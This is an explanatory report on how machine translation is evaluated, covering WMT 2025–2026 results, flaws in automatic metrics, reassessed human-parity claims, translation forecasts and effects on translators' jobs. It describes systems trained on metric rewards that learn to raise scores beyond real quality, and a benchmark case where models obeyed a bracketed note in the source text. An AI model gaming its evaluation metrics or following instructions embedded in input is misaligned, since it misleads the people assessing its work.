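WMT cannot afford to have people judge every entry, so in 2025 the organisers first ranked all the systems automatically. For most languages they combined XCOMET, MetricX, COMETKiwi and two language-model judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in this automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. People then scored a selection of the systems from 0 to 100 in most of these pairs. The table shows some of the pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had ranked first automatically. Its human rank is given as a range where the difference from its neighbours was not statistically significant. Human translations were included as an entry where WMT had them.

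| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training may explain the gap. The developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the rewards came from a larger version of XCOMET and a language-model judge. The automatic ranking used metrics closely related to both. A system trained this way learns to produce better translations, but it also learns whatever else raises the score. Several other systems whose developers had used metrics in training, or to choose among candidate translations, also placed lower in the human ranking than in the automatic one.

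The drop was uneven, though, and training on metrics cannot explain all of it. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote formal Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for spoken Egyptian. Human judges also scored eight other entries below 5, but they gave 77 to GPT-4.1, which was well behind Shy-hunyuan-MT in the automatic ranking. In Maasai, the organisers based the automatic ranking only on a version of chrF, which was not part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reported reward. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in that ranking and sixth with the human judges.

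In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics on that year's translations. For each metric, they measured how often it ranked two systems in the same order as the human judges did, taking into account how certain each difference was. They then repeated the calculation without the systems that might have been tuned to a metric.

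| Metric | What it uses | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained on human scores, no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 |
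| Sentinel-src | Source text only | 0.509 | 0.495 |

Sentinel-src is a control that scores translations without using their text, so its results show roughly what guessing would achieve. COMETKiwi-22 did only slightly better. Three years after WMT advised against using it, BLEU agreed with the human judges better than COMET-22 did. Removing the tuned systems raised COMET-22's agreement to the level of BLEU's, which did not change. BLEU may have become more trustworthy because hardly any developers still train systems to raise their BLEU scores.

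Tuning explains part of the surprise, but COMET-22 rose only to BLEU's level when the tuned systems were removed. Lavie and colleagues mention other possible causes. The 2025 test used harder, longer texts and fewer passages in each language, and its systems covered more languages and a wider range of quality. GPT-4.1 also did not lead on individual passages, where its agreement with the human judges was 0.489, below BLEU's 0.543.

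The UvA-MT team tried a metric that needed no human ratings. It used the average probability that a language model assigned to the words of a translation, which is closely related to perplexity. The metric scored 0.466, worse than the control. The same model had also produced translations for the contest, so it was scoring its own output.

Metrics also missed many complete failures. Lavie and colleagues took the translations that a human judge had scored below 10 points and tested how well each metric identified them, using the best cut-off for that metric. In Serbian, where some systems had used the Latin alphabet instead of the requested Cyrillic, a second human judge had an F1 of 86, GPT-4.1 had 74, COMET-22 had 42 and BLEU had 18.

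### Why a good record may not carry over

Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements of the systems that exist at the time. A high correlation shows that the metric can distinguish between those systems. It is much weaker evidence that the metric can distinguish between systems that are all better than those, or that differ in new ways.

Some arithmetic shows why improvement alone can cause trouble. Suppose a metric's score is a system's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and that this error has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the quality of the systems has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between score and quality is

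10 ÷ √(10² + 3²) ≈ 0.96

Years later all the systems are good, and their quality varies by only 2 points. The correlation is now

2 ÷ √(2² + 3²) ≈ 0.55

The metric is as accurate as before, but it is now a poor guide to which system is best. WMT's 2019 metrics report already had the subtitle "Segment-level and strong MT systems pose big challenges".

The error may also grow in practice. MetricX-25 was trained on human scores of translations made between 2015 and 2023, and later systems do not necessarily make the same mistakes. A program from 2015 would seldom have written fluent prose in the wrong variety of Arabic, so the metrics had little data from which to learn that this is a serious mistake.

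Tuning makes the calculation unreliable in another way, because the metric's error becomes related to the system. If a metric slightly overrates a certain style, an untuned system benefits only by chance, but a system tuned to score well on that metric will adopt the style, even if its developers don't intend this or know about it.

### Using a flawed metric anyway

Automatic scores are still useful when a developer wants to know whether last night's change broke something. The versions before and after the change probably translate in a similar style, so a metric's bias towards a certain style affects both about equally. If developers had to wait months for human judges, they would test far fewer ideas and miss some good ones.

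Shy-hunyuan-MT is evidence for this defence. It fell behind much larger systems in the human evaluation, but it was the strongest of the small open models, leading them in ten language pairs. Its developers trained it on flawed scores and got a very good translator. It is unclear how much of its quality came from those scores, because they also used other kinds of training.

The size of a difference also matters. For the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues estimated that a gap of 0.87 BLEU points, on the 100-point scale, is usually enough to rule out the chance selection of test sentences as the cause. They estimated that 80% confidence that human judges would agree with the ranking requires a gap of about 3 points. A gain of 1 point may therefore be a real improvement in BLEU that readers would not notice, and many researchers had treated a gain of only half a point as meaningful.

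Lavie and colleagues also warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that played a role in its training. Keeping a different kind of metric for the final check takes little effort and would reveal some of the gains that exist only in the score, but not those that come from a fault both metrics share, such as failing to penalize output in the wrong language.

WMT's own procedure shows how filtering by an automatic metric could exclude good systems. The organisers send about 18 systems per language pair to human judges, chosen mostly by automatic rank, with some places reserved for small open models. In Egyptian Arabic, the judges gave nine of the nineteen entries they saw scores below 5, and they never saw about twenty others. IRB-MT, which had one of the worst automatic ranks among those selected, scored 52. Some of the rejected systems may also have written good Egyptian Arabic,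 and having people judge a random few would be an inexpensive way to find out.

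## Have machines reached human parity in translation?

Machines have reached human parity for some languages and some kinds of text, if parity means that judges score their translations as highly as professional human ones. Researchers repeated the tests of 2018 and 2019 under stricter conditions and found that most of the early claims of parity did not hold. Machines have since beaten the human translation in many of WMT's comparisons, and those results are harder to dismiss.

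### The claims, 2016 to 2019

In 2016 Google's researchers wrote that the company's new neural system was "bridging the gap between human and machine translation", which was a claim of progress rather than equality. Microsoft went further in 2018 and announced that it had "achieved human parity" on news translated from Chinese to English. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an escalation, which continued when the software company SDL said it had "cracked" Russian-to-English translation with "near perfect" quality.

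Microsoft defined parity in two ways. Under the first definition, a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges a human translation "to be equivalent to one produced by a machine". This is close to what most people would mean by parity, but it doesn't specify how many judges or translations a test needs. The second definition requires "no statistically significant difference between human quality scores" for the machine's translations of a test set and for human translations of the same texts. Microsoft's result met this second definition. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of single sentences from 0 to 100, and their scores for Microsoft's best system did not differ significantly from their scores for a professional translation.

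WMT's annual comparisons produced similar results. In 2018, an English-to-Czech system scored significantly higher than the human reference. The organisers warned against treating this as parity and mentioned complaints about badly written references, as Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. The 2019 results led to claims that machines had matched human translators from English to Russian and from German to English, and had beaten them from English to German.

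### How a small test can produce parity

Microsoft's second definition treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. Suppose judges compare a human and a machine translation of 100 texts and prefer the human one 58 times. If they had no preference, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time (p ≈ 0.13). By convention, a difference is significant only if this probability is below 5%, so by this definition the machine has reached parity.

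Now suppose the judges compare 1,000 texts and prefer the human translation 580 times. The preference is still 58%, but a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million tests, so the machine has not reached parity. Under this definition, a developer whose system is slightly worse than a person is more likely to reach parity with a smaller test.

Careless judges have a similar effect. If half of them choose at random, a true preference of 58% appears as 54%, which is harder to detect.

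In the smaller test, the human translation won 58 of 100 comparisons, so the confidence interval for its true share of wins plausibly runs from about 48% to 68%. That range includes equality, but also a human translator who wins twice as often as the machine. To support a claim of parity, testers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they will ignore, such as five percentage points either way, and collect enough judgements to rule out a larger one. With that margin, 500 wins in 1,000 would be enough, because the interval would be about 47% to 53%. Likewise, a small safety test that finds no significant danger may not have enough data to rule one out.

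### What happened when others repeated Microsoft's test

Microsoft published its data, so other researchers could test the claim on the same translations. They changed the source texts, the judges and the amount of context.

Half of Microsoft's 2,001 test sentences came from English news. WMT had hired translators to put them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the same language. Toral and colleagues compared two samples of about 22,270 words and found 13% more distinct words in the text originally written in Chinese than in the text translated into it.

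They then asked five judges to rank three translations of each of 503 sentences: the professional one, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. The judges read the sentences in their original order and could see the ones before and after. Two judges were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers whose native language was Chinese. The scores below are ratings that the TrueSkill method calculates from many pairwise comparisons, and only the differences between them matter.

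| Original language | Judges | Human | Microsoft | Google Translate | Human–Microsoft gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | All five | 0.772 | 1.059 | −1.832 | No |
| Chinese | All five | 1.939 | 1.199 | −3.144 | Yes |
| Chinese | Two translators | 2.247 | 1.197 | −3.461 | Yes |
| Chinese | Three researchers | 1.324 | 0.940 | −2.268 | No |

The human translation was clearly better on text originally written in Chinese, while Microsoft's system scored slightly higher on text originally written in English. A test that mixes the two kinds of text can easily produce a result that looks like parity.

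Toral and colleagues found the same pattern in the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on the Chinese originals, a significant lead when those sentences were analysed alone. The lead disappeared on the sentences originally written in English. Microsoft's claim therefore failed on its own ratings when the translated source texts were excluded.

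The choice of judges mattered too. On the same Chinese originals, the three researchers' rankings would have met Microsoft's second definition of parity, while the two translators' rankings would not. The translators also agreed with each other more often. Toral and colleagues measured this with kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

P(A) is how often judges agree, and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance, so κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.254 for the translators and 0.130 for the researchers. Both values are low, and with only two translators, some of the difference may be individual taste. But an earlier project covering 11 languages also found that crowd workers give machine translations higher scores than professionals do.

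Läubli and colleagues tested the effect of context by having judges compare translations of either single sentences or whole news articles. Professional translators chose the translation that conveyed the Chinese better, and native English-speaking revisers chose the one in better English. No judge saw the same text in both forms. To catch judges who were not reading carefully, the researchers included a few decoy items in which one translation had its words shuffled. They recruited a replacement for one reviser who did badly on the decoys.

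| Judged on | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning | Whole article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| English | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| English | Whole article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On single sentences, the translators chose the machine translation slightly more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). On whole articles, they preferred the human translation. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so in an article about a festival in Hong Kong, it called the event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. The human translator used the same name both times. A judge who reads only one of the sentences can't notice that the name has changed.

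The result for meaning was fairly close. Leaving out ties, the translators preferred the human-translated article in 104 of 178 comparisons, again 58%. That preference was statistically significant with 178 comparisons but would not have been with 100. The preference for the human translator's English was stronger, and it was significant even on single sentences.

The quality of the human translation also affects the result, since a poor one is easier to match. Microsoft was not convinced by the human translations in WMT's test set, so it ordered new ones. Toral and colleagues still found important problems in the new translations. Läubli and colleagues ordered another set from a different agency, which had a native English speaker check it. They found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's.

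Microsoft's broader claim, that its system translated Chinese news as well as people do, did not hold up. The result held only for single sentences, where neither crowd workers nor professional translators judging the meaning showed a significant preference for the human translation.

In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019*, Toral (2020) rejected all the claims except human parity from English to German. The original claim for that direction had been that the machine was better than people.

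### WMT's comparisons in 2024 and 2025

WMT later adopted some of the stricter conditions, such as letting judges see each sentence in the context of its document, but machines did better anyway. Entries share first place, as the winning group, when the differences between them are not significant. The human reference was in this group in seven of 11 language pairs in 2024 and, according to Kocmi and colleagues, in six of 15 in 2025.

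The two years are not directly comparable, because WMT changed the languages and chose harder texts for 2025. People were also clearly ahead in at most six of the 15 pairs, because a human reference can share the winning group with machines. In the other nine, at least one machine scored significantly higher than the human reference. The format favors machines, because one human translation competes against many systems, and the best of many entries benefits from luck. A company choosing a system before the results came out might not have chosen the winner.

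Professional annotators also ranked machine translations above the human reference in all three 2024 language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined. The objection that only untrained judges would find machine translations as good as human ones no longer applies to those pairs.

### The human scores from 2026

For 2026, WMT introduced contrastive dynamic human evaluation. In a contrastive evaluation, judges can compare several translations of the same text. Dynamic sampling selects which translations they score, and WMT planned to use it so that people could evaluate nearly every system, instead of only those with good automatic scores.

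*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) calculated averages from the released scores for 16 language pairs. Its authors had entered the competition, and their figures are not WMT's official ranking. The judges marked errors as minor or major, then scored each segment, which could be a paragraph or a whole spoken text, from 0 to 100.

Human translations from scratch came first. Post-edited translations came second when every document counted equally, but eighth when every segment did. The rankings differ because a spoken document was a single segment, while a software document could have as many as 37, so speech has much more influence on an average by document. The post-edited translations did better on speech than on other material. If a leaderboard printed only one of the two averages, readers' impression of post-editing would depend heavily on which one it was.

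The human translations' first place in the overall ranking is weaker evidence of human superiority than it seems. Only six of the 16 language pairs included human translations: Czech to German, Chinese to Japanese, and English to German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. Many of the machine systems were also scored on other pairs, where the texts may have been harder or the judges stricter. Kanojia and colleagues therefore treat positions in the ranking as descriptive only.

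They compared human translations with their own entry on the same segments. For each document, their program chose one of up to 26 machine translations, mainly by its MetricX score.

| Comparison | Segments | Human score | Machine entry's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without speech | 1,096 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| From scratch, speech | 267 | 83.4 | 69.2 |
| Post-edited, without speech | 1,161 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
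| Post-edited, speech | 309 | 83.4 | 63.9 |

People did better in every row, but this entry was not one of the strongest. Its program often chose translations from small specialised models, which human judges liked much less. The entry scored within about two points of the six strongest systems where it kept a translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 14 to 17 points behind them where it kept one from a specialised model.

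Kanojia and colleagues estimate that using only the two large models would have raised their overall score by about 5.4 points. That might have closed nearly all of the 5.7-point gap between their entry and human translation from scratch when speech is included. This rough estimate, which comes from a larger set of segments, suggests that the best machines and the human translators were very close in these pairs, but the data do not establish which was better.

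Speech may be an exception. Human translators scored about the same on speech as on everything else, but Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on documents with video or screenshots and 88.6 on those with text alone. Speech-recognition errors in the transcripts WMT supplied may explain some of this gap, since the judges checked the translations against the original video.

Translations from scratch had more errors per segment than post-edited ones (1.22 against 0.81), but slightly fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36). Post-editing seems to remove many minor errors but leave some major ones, though the two groups of translators may not have worked on the same segments.

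The automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* put post-edited translations far above those made from scratch. People ranked the translations made from scratch first, so the metric probably penalised their freer wording.

### Is the 2024 test set nearly solved?

Strong systems now get very similar automatic scores on WMT's 2024 texts. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, reports scores for 14 systems on an expanded version of the 2024 test set and on the 2026 one. The scores range from 76.6 to 81.8 on the 2024 set and from 68.2 to 84.4 on the 2026 set. Google Translate is level with Cohere's model on the older texts, at 80.8 against 80.6, but more than 15 points behind it on the newer ones.

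The practical ceiling for these scores may be much lower than the maximum of 100. The 2024 scores come from xCOMET, which Kanojia and colleagues also used on the 2025 translations that human judges had liked best. Those near-perfect translations averaged only about 45 to 58, depending on the language pair. The ceiling varies with the texts, so a score of 80 could be close to it for the 2024 set.

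The 2026 scores came from a language model judge, so some of their wider spread may be due to the judge and not the texts. Human judges may also still find differences on the 2024 texts that xCOMET misses. But the 2024 human evaluation found the best English-to-Spanish translations close to flawless, so the test set leaves little room for improvement for that pair at least.

### A benchmark of failures

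As ordinary test sets become too easy, some researchers have begun collecting texts that machines get wrong. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) released the first version of the Last Translation Benchmark in September, with 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

Contributors wrote a text and a correct translation, and an online platform showed them up to ten machine translations. They wrote rules describing the mistakes they found, and a language model checked each translation against the rules. An example qualified only if eight of the ten machine translations broke a rule and the human translation broke none. A second contributor also had to agree that an expert could translate the text correctly. On average, contributors made ten attempts before they had an example to submit.

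One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, refers to a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the holders of a men's record must be men. The human translation used *zdravotníci*, meaning health workers, which passes the rule but omits the detail that the men are nurses. A translation that passes has therefore avoided one particular mistake but may still contain others.

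Other examples require the translator to work out how the writer is using a word. The Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" asks for the English word for *formaggio*, or cheese. Most models translated every word, giving "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. In a Korean conversation at an apple stall, most models had the seller call an elderly customer "Grandma", which is a polite form of address in Korean but suggests a family relationship in English.

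Newer systems can also fail where older ones succeed. One English text to be translated into French contained a bracketed note that the target language should be Japanese. Most language models followed the note and wrote Japanese. Google Translate translated the whole text, including the note, into French.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the text examples, chosen partly for their difficulty. They used six language models to check the rules. Separately, 22 bilingual annotators scored translations of a sample of the benchmark's texts from 0 to 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

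| Translation | Passed all rules | Annotators' score, rules hidden | Annotators' score, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90–99.9% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12–22% | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a pass rate of about 40%. Four of the six checkers passed at least 99% of the human translations.

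These figures do not show how well machines translate ordinary text. If one model failed on one sentence in ten and another on one in 10,000, contributors could, with enough effort, fill a benchmark with either model's failures, and each model would score close to zero on the benchmark built from its own. The human score is high because contributors could submit an example only if their own translation passed. People would do badly on a benchmark built from texts that a professional had mistranslated and most machines had not. Zouhar and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and warn against using it to estimate typical quality.

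It does show that many models make some of the same mistakes. Contributors never saw translations by GPT-5.6 Luna, so they could not have chosen texts because it mistranslated them, but it still passed only 15% to 23%. Models released since September may do better.

Before reading the rules, annotators scored Gemini only 4.4 points behind the human translation, even on texts chosen because machines fail on them. After they read the rules, the gap grew to 22.7 points. They may at first have overlooked mistakes in fluent text, as Bar-Hillel feared in 1960 that readers would, or noticed some of them but cared about them less than the contributors did. In either case, judges without the rules can score two translations almost equally when one contains a serious error.

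The models could also usually avoid a mistake when the prompt warned them about it. Adding the contributors' rules to the prompt raised their average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some rules contained the answer, such as one saying that "babka" means a pastry, so the increase doesn't prove that the models already had the necessary knowledge. The models rarely foresaw the mistakes themselves. When they wrote their own rules before translating, their pass rate was only 13.0%.

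### Where parity holds

The evidence for parity is strongest from English to German. The parity claim for that pair was the only one from WMT 2019 that reassessment upheld, and in 2024 several systems ranked above both professional translations in the test. Machines also outranked the human reference from English to Spanish and from Japanese to Chinese in 2024, and in nine of the 15 pairs in 2025. Ten WMT 2026 pairs, including English to Kazakh and English to Belarusian, have no human translation, so a high score shows that judges liked the output but not that a professional translation would have scored the same.

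Parity is also better established for ordinary written text, such as news, than for speech or for posts that readers need a screenshot to understand. Systems that do well on average can still mistranslate jokes, idioms and references to local customs, but nobody has measured how often this happens in everyday use.

In 2018, the evidence for parity depended on crowd workers reading isolated sentences. Since then, professional annotators and people reading in context have also rated mach  translations as equal to or better than human ones. None of these tests shows that a machine matches the best available translator. WMT compares systems with whatever human translations it has, and in 2024 its two English-to-German references ranked sixth and ninth among 19 entries.

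Candide's advantage was fluency, but *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found recent machine systems ahead of a human reference on accuracy and clearly behind it on fluency. When the evaluation gave balanced weight to both, the human reference, Claude 3.5 and a system from the company Dubformer were statistically tied. A buyer might reasonably choose machine translation for instruction manuals and a human translator for novels.

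## How well was the milestone predicted, and what followed when systems neared it?

At the 1954 demonstration, Dostert predicted when machine translation would become practical, and *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, printed his prediction in full. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) ruled out fully automatic translation of human quality. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. In 2022 the Rome company Translated extrapolated from its own records in *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*.

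| Forecast | What exactly it predicted | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Computer translation in "important functional areas of several languages" "may well be" a fact in five years, perhaps three | 1957–1959 | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Without human help, machines will "never approach" the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific text | No date | Wrong, at least for ordinary written text in some languages |
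| Researchers, 2016 | Even odds that AI can translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person, for most types of text and most popular languages | 2024 | Probably right, but graders disagreed |
| Researchers, 2016 | Even odds that AI can translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 2026 | Unclear |
| Researchers, 2016 | Even odds that AI can match a team of experts on a newly discovered language, using one bilingual document | 2033 | Not yet due |
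| Translated, 2022 | Top professionals will need only one second per word to check and correct machine output | About 2028 | Not yet due |

### Could anyone tell whether the forecasts came true?

Dostert did not say which areas or languages would count or how good the translations had to be, and his "may well" committed him to very little. Still, ALPAC's 1966 conclusions show that he was wrong if he meant useful translation of general scientific text by 1959. Dostert was more exact about the number of rules needed, estimating that scientific and technical literature might take as many as 100. In a newspaper version that Hutchins quotes, 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. Dostert's own group soon abandoned the 1954 codes, so it never tested that estimate.

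Bar-Hillel's prediction that machines would "never" reach the milestone could be refuted by one good enough system, though no amount of waiting could confirm it. WMT's judges have now scored machine translations above professional ones in several language pairs. Learning machines eventually produced these translations, but in 1962 Bar-Hillel still dismissed such machines as premature at best.

He also saw no prospect of "revolutionary changes" in translation, a prediction nobody can grade without deciding what counts as revolutionary. To support it, he calculated that 100 scientists reading a page of machine output would lose ten hours in total, while the page would save a translator only two. ALPAC later made a similar calculation. His reasoning holds only while machine output stays hard to read.

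The 2016 survey asked a fairly clear question, but the paper's abstract describes it imprecisely. According to the abstract, researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. The question, which 42 researchers answered, was about matching someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", a much lower standard than outperforming humans in general. The task also only had to be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

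Even with this wording, people disagreed about whether AI had reached the milestone. Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks in the survey that February and judged that AI could not yet translate as well as bilingual humans. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also marked the milestone as not reached. But a reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's analysis, had judged it reached after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The comments also included reports from two bilingual friends, described there as "questionable anecdata".

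WMT's human translations come from professionals, so they don't directly show whether machines translate better than amateurs. But a machine that matches professionals presumably does, so the forecast was probably about right for the languages in which machines had reached parity by 2024.

The item about subtitled films may never be clearly resolved. A language with an unlimited supply of such films would almost certainly have plenty of translated text too, so nobody has much reason to build a system that learns from films alone.

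Later surveys did not produce a consensus. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports nine researchers' forecasts from 2019 for "human-level translation". The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, but individual answers ranged from one year to 200. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers to the 2016 translation question when it was asked again in 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who had to name a date, the average answer was about 2.7 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

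Across the whole 2016 survey, Levermore judged that ten tasks had become feasible by early 2023, compared with the nine or so that the researchers' answers implied. He also calculated a Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the forecasts, so a perfect score is 0. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first.

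### Extrapolating from editing time

Translated based its forecast on more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators. It measured the time professionals spent per word checking and correcting machine translations. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023. At that rate, roughly 0.2 seconds a year, it would take about five more years to reach one second. Translated chose one second as the target because, it says, professionals take that long to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

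The company said only "within the next several years", while MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* reported about six years. A bigger difficulty is that the same straight line would reach zero in about 2033, which is impossible because translators need time to read the text they correct. The line must flatten at some point, possibly before it reaches one second.

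The average also excludes sentences that the translators did not change. Suppose they correct 500 of every 1,000 sentences at 2 seconds per word, and a better system leaves only 100 to correct, at the same speed. The translators now correct 80% fewer sentences, but the measured editing time is still 2 seconds per word. The data cover only six major European languages, so even reaching the target would be weak evidence about translation in general, and weaker still about the "singularity in AI" in the company's title.

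Translated has since charted its progress towards "language singularity" in errors per 1,000 words, in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*. The company could therefore reach its goal by one of its two measures but not the other.

A precise measure can still measure the wrong thing. *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses BLEU to compare machines with professional translators. Anyone with the reference translations can calculate the score, but BLEU can rate a false translation above an accurate paraphrase.

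### What happened to translators

The job market for translators began to weaken around 2010, long before machines came close to parity. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped then, as Google Translate became popular. Their pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked and began to decline, and more recently the number of translators has fallen. The timing alone does not show that Google Translate was responsible, since many economies were also recovering from a recession.

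Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) tested the connection by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States, where uptake of Google Translate varied after its release as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where more people used it. Such comparisons can mislead because the places may differ in other ways. For instance, a city with growing foreign trade might have both more Google Translate users and more work for translators, which would hide some of the harm to employment.

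To deal with this, the two economists also used an instrumental variable, which affects how much people use Google Translate but does not affect translators' jobs in any other way. If employment still varies with that variable, the software is the likely cause. This method also gave a negative result, but it depends on the variable having no other effect on those jobs, which is hard to prove.

Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a news summary of the study, reports that a slight rise in Google Translate use led to a 0.71% drop in translator job growth, or about 28,000 fewer jobs. Because the estimate concerns growth, it can include jobs that employers never created as well as any they cut. The study also found less need for bilingual skills in other industries.

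Earlier research seems to contradict this, but both findings can be true. The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, reported in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not cut the number of postings. If growing trade would have raised vacancies by 10% and machine translation cancelled the increase, postings would stay flat even though translators had lost work. The OECD's data also end before language models replaced earlier translation systems.

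There is less evidence about pay and daily work, and some of it comes from companies with an interest in the answer. The company Translated said in 2022 that its freelancers earned 25% more on average because it also paid them for words the machine had processed. It expected requests for professional translation to grow at least tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the recent fall in the number of translators. In *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, the company says the work is shifting from finding the right words to verifying a draft, which it presents as less tiring. The Financial Times describes the change as de-skilling, and its columnist thinks automated tools also make specialists' work seem less valuable.

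The law still requires a person for some translation. For example, the American health care rule requires human review of critical texts, and evidence of parity would not change that.

Customers may also want better translations than one professional can provide. The company Translated reported in 2022 that machine output had about 50 errors per 1,000 words, which fell to about 10 after one professional's review and 5 after a second. A machine that only equals one professional would not be enough for a customer who pays for the second review. In a later test by the company, at least two of three professionals accepted 65% of the sentences from its own system, Lara, as suitable for professional use, compared with 54% to 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o. Newer systems probably do better.

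### The argument that general AI is not a milestone

The job market for translators weakened gradually, starting before machine translation reached human parity. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, expect something similar from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can outperform people at many different tasks. They argue that the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and had an immediate effect on the war, whereas AGI would have neither property.

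People already disagreed in 2025 about whether OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, and better definitions would not necessarily help. One definition requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. No laboratory can test this, because the result depends partly on what society allows. For example, an AI system cannot do a medical researcher's whole job if nobody lets it run experiments on people. Definitions based on test scores are easier to check, but they encourage developers to raise the scores without making the systems more useful.

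Kapoor and Narayanan also expect the economic effects to be slow. Companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise work before a new technology makes much difference, which took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about danger, distinguishing capability (the capacity to solve specified tasks) from power (the ability to change the surrounding world). They argue that because people decide how much power to give a system, they can keep it under supervision and stay in control however capable it becomes.

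Machine translation supports the claim that there is no single decisive date. Growth in the number of translators slowed around 2010, when machine translations were still plainly worse than human ones, rather than in 2018, when Microsoft announced human parity. Machine translation gives less support to the idea that effects take decades to arrive, because the slowdown came at about the time a free app appeared. A free app requires no staff training or reorganisation. Translation may be unusual in this, because a customer can paste in a text and use the result straight away.

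### Harm without wide adoption

Adoption matters for effects that depend on many people changing how they work, but some harms need only one user. If a model could guide someone with basic training through making a dangerous pathogen, slow adoption of AI in hospitals and factories would not prevent an attack. Similarly, a cyberattack carried out with AI can harm people who don't use AI themselves.

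In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra outlines Narayanan's reasons for expecting the outside world to slow AI down. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to learn from failures in real conditions, which take time to occur, and customers may not want to be test subjects. These limits are weaker for attackers, who don't need their victims' consent and can accept failing nine times in ten if failure does them little harm.

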